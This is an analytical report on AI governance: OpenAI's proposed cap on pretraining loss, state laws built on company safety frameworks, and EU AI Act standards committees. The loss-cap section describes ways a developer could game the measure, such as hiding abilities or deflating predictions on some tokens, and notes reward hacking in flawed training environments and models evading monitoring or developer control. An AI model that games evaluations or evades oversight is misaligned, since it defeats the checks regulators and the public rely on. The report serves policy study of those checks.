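If the industry had agreed on a minimum loss of 0.88, OpenAI would have had to hold back GPT-4.5, which had a loss of 0.876. The cap would have allowed the more capable reasoning model o3, which had a loss of 0.902 but scored 12 points higher on the index. Loss also tracked ability poorly among Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

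The index also deserves some scrutiny, because Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, built it. Anthropic started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the subject, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones. Outsiders cannot rerun the internal benchmarks, just as they cannot rerun tests on OpenAI's private codebase.

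Epoch AI's public index supports Kaplan's general point. It scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, so ability rose by 4.4 points while loss barely moved. On Anthropic's index the gain was 6.5. These figures count heavily against a cap on loss alone, but OpenAI did not quite propose that. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and conceded from the start that loss does not capture progress after pretraining.

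### Ways around a cap

Kaplan also thinks developers could game the measure very easily. In 凤凰网's account, a company could change its training so that the loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. On most tests, developers have some reason not to do this, because they normally want good scores to show their customers. A cap reverses that incentive by giving a company more freedom when its score is worse.

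Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describe an extreme case in which a developer builds a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. Any auditor would notice that, but a milder version might be harder to spot. Suppose one token in every hundred belongs to some avoided group, and the model rates those tokens about 160,000 times less likely than it should. Each one adds about 12 to the total loss, so the average rises by 0.12, and a model with a true loss of 0.76 is measured at 0.88.

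An auditor could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by briefly retraining the model to bring out abilities that the developer had hidden. Larsen and colleagues think this might work, but that it would sometimes be unclear whether a company had cheated. For example, a developer might train its models to predict several tokens at once or divide words into tokens in a new way, and either change could have an honest purpose. Larsen and colleagues still consider loss harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, because loss is at least a concrete number.

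Kaplan's third concern is that companies barred from improving pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers this more dangerous, because a model rewarded for results can learn to get them in ways its designers did not intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, and reports evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, a limit on pretraining could make models less safe at any given level of ability.

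A company could also keep looking for better pretraining methods without using them in a large model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) mentions this as another of Anthropic's worries, and Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stock of unused improvements an "overhang". Someone might steal the improvements, or the company might apply them all at once when the limit rose. Progress would then jump back towards where it would have been without a cap. Larsen and colleagues note that nearly every proposal for slowing AI has some version of this problem.

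### How much a cap would slow progress

Kaplan's examples show that ability can rise while loss stays the same, but not how fast it usually does so. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the rate from 19 reasoning models with open weights, which anyone can download and test. Their developers released them between January 2025 and July 2026, and they ranged from 8 billion parameters to a trillion. For each one, Ivanov measured the loss of the base model, meaning the version before any later training, and looked up the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A linear formula then fitted the scores:

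score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The constant c, the number of points that models gained each year at the same loss, was 6.9 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). Over the same period, the best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year in total, so c was 52 per cent of the total (interval 35 to 75 per cent).

So about half of the progress came without any improvement in pretraining. Ivanov concludes that if the same held for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of AI progress. The formula explained 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and the main estimate changed little under simple variations of the method. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that OpenAI measured loss only on code, a growing part of what recent models learn from, so Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code and a mixture of other material. All three gave much the same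 result.

There is more doubt about whether the estimate applies to closed models under a cap, and Ivanov acknowledges this uncertainty. Nobody restricted pretraining during those 18 months, so developers divided their effort as they liked. Under a cap, they would move staff and chips into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at run time, and ability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than Ivanov measured. But it might rise more slowly if training after pretraining soon reaches the limit of what a given base model can support.

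OpenAI's history suggests that models can improve a great deal while their loss stays the same. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Most of OpenAI's progress between them came from later training and the shift to reasoning models. A cap set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and little else until 2026.

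Larsen and colleagues go further, finding it plausible that existing base models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI system that outperforms the best human AI researchers. That system could then probably build still smarter ones despite the cap. They still think the proposal would be good, though less good than some alternatives. They believe it would buy time even if companies later caught up, and that a first shared standard would give people something to amend when they noticed its gaps. They would like the proposal much more if it also restricted research into better pretraining methods.

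They support a cap only if a reasonable third party adjudicates it, and they note that Pachocki's post does not specify one.

### Whom a cap would favour

A poorly designed cap could favour one company by accident. Loss is an average per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out within hours that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 1,000, a company that splits the passage into 1,250 tokens reports a loss of 0.80, while one that splits it into 1,500 reports 0.67. A cap that barred losses below 0.70 would stop only the second company's model.

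Three OpenAI employees soon replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. They were right about the adjustment. Dividing the total by the number of characters gives both models the same score, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Davidmanheim objected more to the procedure, in which one competitor drafts a rule and the others have to notice the flaw and explain why it needs fixing.

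The choice of test text is harder for outsiders to correct. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so, as oaoage notes, outsiders can compare how fast the two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. A common limit would require a shared test dataset, which Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble fairly easily. Until somebody does, each developer controls the text, the calculation and the published number.

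Even if those problems were solved, it would be hard to say who would gain from a cap. There is no proposed number to analyse, so what follows is inference. A cap would seem to hurt the leading companies most, since they would have to stop while the rest caught up. But OpenAI and Anthropic both have unreleased models with a lower loss than any they sell. Pachocki named no starting date, so it isn't clear whether a cap would apply to existing models. If it did not, the two companies would keep models that no newcomer could match in pretraining.

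Companies that are good at later training would also benefit, because competition would shift there. These include OpenAI, which improved its products for years at almost the same loss, and Anthropic, which has thousands of training environments. Run-time compute would also matter more because, as Pachocki acknowledges in his post, letting a model reason before it answers does not lower its loss. A cap would therefore favour companies with plenty of chips, as a compute threshold would.

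Smaller developers would have less to fear from this instrument than from many others. A loss test costs little to run, and a cap does not constrain a company whose models have losses far above it. Audits to catch gaming would be expensive, but they would fall mainly on companies close to the limit. A cap on loss alone looks more likely to be too lenient than to entrench large companies, because every leading company could go on building more capable models while keeping its promise.

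Simple self-interest does not explain OpenAI's conduct. Pachocki published the loss figures while acknowledging that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Anthropic had been more guarded a few weeks earlier. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Anthropic released its own curve only after OpenAI did, and included three unreleased models.

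The public criticism from a rival is also reassuring, especially because Kaplan mostly objected that the cap was too weak. Anthropic stood to benefit from that weakness as much as anyone. A competitor would more predictably object to a rule that treated it unfairly, such as a cap on loss per token. This is some evidence that competition between developers can expose leniency as well as bias. Relying on it would be unwise, since next time the companies might all prefer to leave a gap alone.

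Kaplan would track three measures alongside loss: the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These would cover much of what loss misses, but they again raise the question of who does the measuring. For the first, Anthropic uses its own index. For the third, it proposed measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), including the share of its research that AI performs. Like OpenAI, Anthropic prefers measures it already tracks, which can unintentionally bias the choice of measure.

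Anthropic also plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They could check a loss score, but METR's experience suggests that access would not be enough. METR's evaluators saw a lot, but the company they were assessing could decide how much of the evidence the public saw. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a standards body that could in principle adjudicate a cap, but it would be restraining the same companies that set it up. To satisfy Larsen and colleagues, an adjudicator would have to choose the test text, inspect the training data for signs of gaming, and be free to publish a score that the developer disliked.

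## Company safety frameworks that became the model for laws

OpenAI's cap on loss is still a proposal, but legislators have already written another instrument designed by developers, the safety framework, into law. In a safety framework, a company lists the dangerous capabilities its models might acquire and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 as a voluntary policy. California's attorney general can now sue a large developer for breaking its own framework, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. In all three states, the developer still decides most of what the framework contains.

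### From company policy to statute

Anthropic based its Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in the biology behind weapons, the company had to have stricter protections against misuse and theft. It called these sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, since nobody yet knew what such models would need.

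Reviewing the first two and a half years of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies and that these would become industry standards or inform legislation. OpenAI, with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies with comparable frameworks.

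Governments first endorsed the idea without legislating. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks in which each would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they meet the AI Act's duties while harmonised standards are still missing. Signing is voluntary. Signatories with systemic-risk models must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. These signatories must also look for other risks, test their models rigorously and give their frameworks to the European Commission's AI Office. But they define their own risk tiers, decide when a risk is acceptable,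 and choose the specific tests and most of the safeguards.

California followed in September 2025 with SB 53. In the act's opening findings, legislators described voluntary frameworks as "an industry best practice" but found that not all developers disclosed enough (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) repeats that finding almost word for word. Illinois came third with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) treats the three laws as one regulatory template.

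### What the state laws fix

New York and Illinois adopted California's thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and, for the heavier duties, $500 million in annual revenue. All three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, and to which a frontier model materially contributes in one of three ways:

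- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A large developer must then publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics. One topic is how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company. The statutes list the topics but don't specify what an adequate approach would be.

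| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of catastrophic risk | In the law | Same | Same |
| Capability thresholds, tests and safeguards | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| Outside check | Developer describes its use of third parties | Same | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
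| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Power to add duties | Legislature | A state office may require more disclosure | Legislature |

These laws make it illegal for a large developer to violate its own safety framework, which risked embarrassment when such policies were voluntary. They also prohibit a large developer from making materially false statements about how it manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. However, the penalties are small for companies this large.

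### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* points out. Under section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor examines "compliance with the requirements of this Section". The section requires a developer to publish a framework on the ten topics, follow it, keep it up to date, report on new models and avoid misleading statements. An auditor can check these public criteria. In principle, an outside audit could also judge whether a developer's thresholds and safeguards are good enough. But the section sets no maximum level of danger and no minimum safeguard, so on those points the auditor can compare the company only with its own framework.

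Suppose that 5 per cent of novices can complete one step in making a biological weapon without help, and that two companies each release a model that raises the figure to 20 per cent, without adding extra safeguards. Company A had promised extra safeguards once a model doubled the novices' success rate, and Company B only once a model multiplied it by ten. The auditor would have to report a material deviation at Company A, which could face a penalty of up to $1 million, but could give Company B a clean report. Although both companies did the same thing and created the same danger, Company A risks a penalty because it promised more, which gives every developer a reason to promise less.

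An attorney general might argue that an absurdly high threshold does not satisfy the act. That case would be hard to win, because the act only requires the company to describe how it defines its thresholds.

The audit is still useful because it would catch a company that ignored its own rules, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover. The auditor may see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, must assess its internal controls in detail, and may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but cannot make the fee depend on the result. The public gets a summary and a redacted report, and the act guarantees state officials only a redacted copy.

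### When the author revises the framework

Under all three laws, a developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with the reason for it, within 30 days. It may rewrite the framework at any time without official approval, and the two best-known frameworks show how a company can use that freedom.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even so, the strength of OpenAI's safeguards could now depend partly on its least careful competitor.

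Anthropic had a similar provision. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its original policy, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. The first version allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version, from October 2024, widened the exception so that Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. The exception was in a footnote, and many readers believed the promise to pause was unconditional.

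In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise from the third version of its safety framework. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It moves several former commitments into the second group, including a security standard meant to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model. Anthropic still intends to delay development if it has a highly capable model and a clear lead over every competitor, but that commitment does not apply if it believes others are close behind.

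Anthropic's main reason was that a company that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones and lose its ability to do safety research. It also found its thresholds much more ambiguous than it had expected. And the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but came round to it, because they prefer an honest policy to promises that a company will not keep. They point out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard, and they value its new risk reports, which also cover some models it uses only internally. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own promises and cite Anthropic as an excuse. They also note that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

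Anthropic acknowledged that it could have kept the policy's old structure and defined the still-undefined upper levels so that compliance was easy, but it decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Outsiders would have found such definitions very hard to criticise, since there were no earlier ones to compare them with.

The threshold for AI that does AI research shows how much a revision can alter. Before February, one threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Crossing it obliged the company to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version kept only a higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July the company had reworded it again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets two alternative conditions:

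- models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost;
- AI progress has doubled in speed, or Anthropic expects it to, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling the speed of progress is more demanding than it sounds, because gains multiply. If a normal year triples both compute and the efficiency of algorithms, the combined gain is ninefold. Fitting two such years into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity might not be enough, because doubling the inputs to research does not always double the rate of progress. Under the policy, Anthropic itself determines whether the threshold has been met.

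Version 3.4 was the fifth version in less than five months. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast. Anthropic's board must approve each change after consulting the trust that elects most of its members, but everyone in that process works for or oversees Anthropic.

None of this necessarily changed Anthropic's legal duties. The company keeps a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for laws such as SB 53, and its voluntary policy explicitly does not adopt the statutory definition of catastrophic risk. In February, for instance, it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, although California's definition includes them. The separation protects the legal minimum from changes to the voluntary policy, but it also meant Anthropic could withdraw its best-known safety promise without having to ask whether the law allowed it.

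### How far developers shaped the laws

The clearest evidence of industry influence comes from New York. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains. A court or an attorney general could have applied that test regardless of what the company's own safety framework said.

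Governor Kathy Hochul crossed out the text that December and replaced it with wording nearly identical to California's, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Her version dropped the ban on unreasonable risk and a requirement for detailed safety standards. Axios also reported that AI companies and start-ups had been urging New York to follow SB 53 more closely. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a clash between the technology industry and sponsors who wanted stronger rules. Hochul signed the act on 19 December and the replacement text the following March. The law takes effect in January 2027.

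By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this comes closer to capture than anything in the history of the compute thresholds. The industry asked for a change, and the law moved in that direction. It is harder to show that the change was against the public interest. "Unreasonable risk" is vague, and developers could reasonably have complained that they would not know in advance what it forbade. Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, since matching rules in two large states would come closer to a national standard while Congress did nothing. Telling these explanations apart would require evidence about her reasons.

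The same revision gave well-funded newcomers with few sales more relief than it gave the market leaders, which does not look like entrenchment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million in compute. The final act puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million.

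There is also evidence that developers did not write the template themselves. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of SB 53, lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors. Illinois later added an audit, which made its law stricter than the other two, and the Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that only five legislators in the two chambers voted against it. The companies may have supported the bill because they wanted outside checks, or because they noticed that the audit would test them against their own promises.

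In Europe the complaints have been about access. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that developers had dedicated workshops with the experts drafting the Code of Practice, while civil society groups had far fewer opportunities to take part. Unequal access is a reason to look closely at the text, but it does not show what the developers obtained. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Its refusal is some evidence that the code was not written to suit the whole industry, though refusing a voluntary code had fairly minor consequences.

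The best-known accusation of capture came in October 2025 from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, who said Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a surge of state regulation that he said was harming start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from its main duties. He added that Anthropic sells to many start-ups and would gain nothing by damaging them.

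The text of SB 53 supports Amodei on this point. A start-up that never trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has no duties as a frontier developer. A start-up that trains a larger model but has low revenue must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, which is a small barrier compared with the cost of training. The sponsorship of SB 53 also makes it doubtful that one company was chiefly responsible for the state laws.

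Sacks was right that Anthropic meant to influence regulation, since the company has written that its own policy was intended to do so. But no evidence has emerged that it meant to turn regulation against the public. If Anthropic's role deserves suspicion, the better reason is that it helped popularise a lenient kind of rule, under which each developer sets its own limits.

### OpenAI's plan to make the template national

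In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal law based on the three state laws. Under this approach, which it called "reverse federalism", the states develop a common model, Congress adopts it, and federal law then overrides state laws on the same risks. Regulation that began as company policy would become the only regulation in the country for those risks. OpenAI described the state laws as a foundation. Its proposal would also require the most capable models to be evaluated before release by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department.

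In a line-by-line analysis of the plan for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan found that CAISI would have little power. It could recommend safeguards but not block a release. If it missed its deadline, which would be more likely when it was busy, the developer could release the model without penalty. The annual audits, like those in Illinois, would test only whether a company followed its own framework. The company would also decide what to redact from its public reports, and the permitted reasons would be broad enough to cover almost anything.

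Khan is most concerned that Congress could override the state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop ways of measuring some of the risks in the plan, such as loss of control. In the meantime, the country might have neither working state laws nor a working federal one. OpenAI also wants CAISI to develop these measurements with developers, using data the developers supply. Khan argues that a neutral law based on benchmarks the industry wrote is "in effect, an industry regime".

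Khan proposes that CAISI publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text, but does not call for excluding the companies, which have most of the relevant expertise. Developers do not all want the same thing. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

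### The case for copying what companies already do

Legislators had a practical reason to start from company frameworks. They knew that developers could publish one and keep releasing products, because several had already done so. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections into effect in May 2025 and found them feasible at reasonable cost. Even Khan considers published frameworks and transparency reports the part of OpenAI's plan that Congress could enact soonest, since it could start from existing documents. A legal duty to match the leaders also improves on the practice of companies that had disclosed little.

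This argument covers only what companies had tried. Anthropic's experience at the higher levels was discouraging, and the company cites a study in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". The practices a company has shown to be workable are also those it was willing to pay for, so a law that copies them raises the standard for laggards but requires little more of the leaders.

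A better defence of leaving thresholds and tests out of the statute is that they can soon become outdated. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so those tests can no longer show that a model is safe. Passing them does not show that a model is dangerous either. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. If a legislature had written a biology test into law in 2023, it would probably be stuck with a useless test today.

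But this is a reason to let someone revise the tests quickly, not necessarily the developer. A public office could do it if it had enough staff and access. New York has created the nearest equivalent, an office in its Department of Financial Services that large developers pay for. It can write rules to implement the act and demand further disclosures, including copies of the frameworks. Anthropic itself wrote in July that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. None of the three state laws expressly gives anyone the power to reject an inadequate argument.

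## Technical standards committees under the EU AI Act

The three state laws let each developer set its own limits, whereas a committee writes common limits for many AI products sold in the European Union. The AI Act puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, helps to run critical infrastructure or assists the police. General-purpose models have separate rules and, for now, the Code of Practice. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, allow for human oversight and make the system accurate enough, but the Act rarely specifies what level is sufficient. Private standards bodies supply most of that detail, through experts who often work for companies that the Act regulates.

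### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985 EU product laws have generally set broad "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. Two private associations, CEN and CENELEC, write them for AI. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, and in June 2021 they set up a joint committee on AI called JTC 21. The European Commission described the procedure in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions:

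1. The Commission requests the standards. It first did so for AI in 2023 and revised the request in 2025.
2. Experts appointed by the national bodies draft the text in JTC 21's working groups. Commission officials attend and advise but do not draft.
3. CEN and CENELEC invite public comments on the draft.
4. The national bodies hold a formal vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

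Once the Commission has listed a standard, any company that follows it has a "presumption of conformity", which means the law treats the company as meeting the requirements the standard covers. A company may choose another method, but must then show that it satisfies the Act. Most providers of high-risk systems assess their own products, so the standard is often the main thing they check them against.

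The Commission can refuse to list a standard. It can also restrict or withdraw a listing if the European Parliament or a member state objects. It cannot rewrite the technical content, but the Act allows it to issue its own "common specifications" if the standards are inadequate.

### What "acceptable" risk leaves open

Article 9 of the Act requires a company to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until what remains is "acceptable". It gives no figure. Suppose a company sells software that screens job applications, and that 10,000 qualified men and 10,000 qualified women apply through it each year. The software wrongly rejects 6 per cent of the men and 9 per cent of the women. For €400,000 the company could bring the women's rate down to 7 per cent, which would save 200 women a year from a wrongful rejection. The drafters could write at least three different rules:

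- They could set a numerical limit, for instance that the two rates may differ by no more than one percentage point. The company would have to pay for the improvement.
- They could prescribe a procedure, in which the company measures the gap, sets its own limit and records its reasons. A company that chose a limit of four points could leave the software alone.
- They could let the company weigh the harm against its own costs. If it expected the gap to lose it only €150,000 in sales, it could again do nothing.

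The drafters argued over how to define risk. International standards bodies define it as risk to the organisation that uses the standard. An expert who sat on both the European and the international AI committees told Corporate Europe Observatory (*Bias baked in*, 2025) that this definition would have let companies balance people's rights against profit. The Commission rejected the definition because the Act concerns risks to the public.

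Choosing between a limit and a procedure is harder. Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, said that standards bodies tend to prefer procedures, which makes it harder to enforce a particular outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, warned that a company could meet every requirement and still sell a harmful system. Procedures have a practical advantage because no single percentage would suit both a hiring tool and a system that controls a power station. But the Commission's checklist for reviewing standards calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. When its staff reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, they found that the level of technical detail was one of the main problems.

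### Who drafts and who votes

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles linked to it. It found 143 people.

| Background | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
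| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others (the remainder) | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory's headline figure, that 55 per cent of the members represent corporate interests, depends on counting consultancies along with corporations. It had some reason to combine them, since consultants need not disclose their clients, and its sources said that large companies hire them to speak in countries where the companies have no office. But some consultants may attend mainly because they sell compliance advice. They would gain little from a lenient standard and more from a complicated one.

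The sample is also incomplete, since the Commission put the number of experts at more than 200. If there were exactly 200, the sample would be missing 57 of them, and the corporate and consultancy share could be anywhere from 39 to 68 per cent. Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm that everyone who claimed to be a member was telling the truth. It saw no reason to suspect bias in the self-reporting, though people who sell services probably advertise their committee work more than civil servants do.

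By contrast, JTC 21's own questionnaire, launched in March 2025, found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission. The Commission gave no response rate or breakdown, and the results are on a platform that requires a login. The two counts may be compatible, since the committee may have classed many consultants as independents, which alone could turn a corporate majority into a minority.

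The national committees provide firmer evidence, because a few publish their membership and the national bodies cast the votes. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch AI committees when Corporate Europe Observatory counted them. Civil society had 4 per cent of the French seats and 2 of the 89 British ones. A multinational with several European offices can join several national committees at once. One expert described realising that people from seven countries who supported the same point "all have the same line manager".

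Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on JTC 21, Amazon had two and Google at least one. The companies with the most people on the committee were not mainly frontier developers, and Corporate Europe Observatory named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, most of which sent only one person.

Civil society groups find it hard to take part in the committees' work. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation described following it as a full-time job, and one non-profit expert waited nine months for access to the documents. Experts usually pay for their own travel. The EU funds four organisations that represent consumers, workers, environmental interests and small firms, but they have no vote. The trade unions' grant averages €366,000 a year and has to cover all kinds of standards, not just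 those for AI.

These groups still have some influence. The small-business organisation chairs the working group that drafts the standards on risk and quality management, and the consumer organisation has experts in every working group.

### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission had wanted the standards in 2025. Its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, reported soon after the Act's adoption that the experts were struggling to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. One dispute, over the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, lasted more than a year. The standard covers how an organisation manages its AI work. An expert on both committees said that large American companies pushed to use it for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the same subject.

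The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable because its aim and concept of risk differed from the Act's. JTC 21 wrote a new standard, EN 18286, and followed ISO/IEC 42001 only where it fitted the Act.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. The law firm CMS reports that these included fewer stages before publication and a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. A smaller group would also seem to give each remaining drafter more influence.

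EN 18286, published in July 2026, was the first standard written for the Act, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It gained legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert). A company that follows it can presume that its quality management system meets the Act, but not that its product is accurate or that the remaining risks are acceptable. Other standards in the series cover accuracy and risk.

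The delay in the standards led to a change in the law. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law came into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). The amending law gives the late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, and also mentions delays in setting up national authorities and assessment bodies (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

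The postponement helped every company that sells high-risk AI, whether or not it had anyone on the committee. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies had deliberately caused delays to keep the work at the international level. They offered no direct proof, and honest disagreement over a new subject would have looked much the same. But a company that dislikes the duties now has a reason to prolong the next argument. The Commission could reduce that incentive by writing common specifications when a committee runs late. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plan to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

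### Private standards as a second best

*Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) is the fullest defence of leaving such work to private bodies. Mueller and Yoo argue that critics should compare these bodies with real governments, not with an ideal regulator that is at once expert, democratic, fast and cheap. In their view, an open process that seeks consensus brings together the people who understand a technology best, whose interests often differ from the public's, and representatives of the public, who often can't turn its values into workable rules. They also expect such a process to adapt faster than legislation and to work across borders. They accept that industry may capture it, but think careful design and government support can keep the risk manageable.

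This argument supports only part of the European system. Mueller and Yoo are writing about voluntary standards that compete for users, and they cite the AI Act as an example of the traditional regulation they want to improve on. A company may ignore a harmonised standard, but no rival standard offers the same legal protection, so there is little competition to expose a bad one. The argument also relies on more openness than JTC 21 offers, since its membership list is closed and its minutes are unpublished. The process was also slow, with more than three years between the Commission's first request and the first listing.

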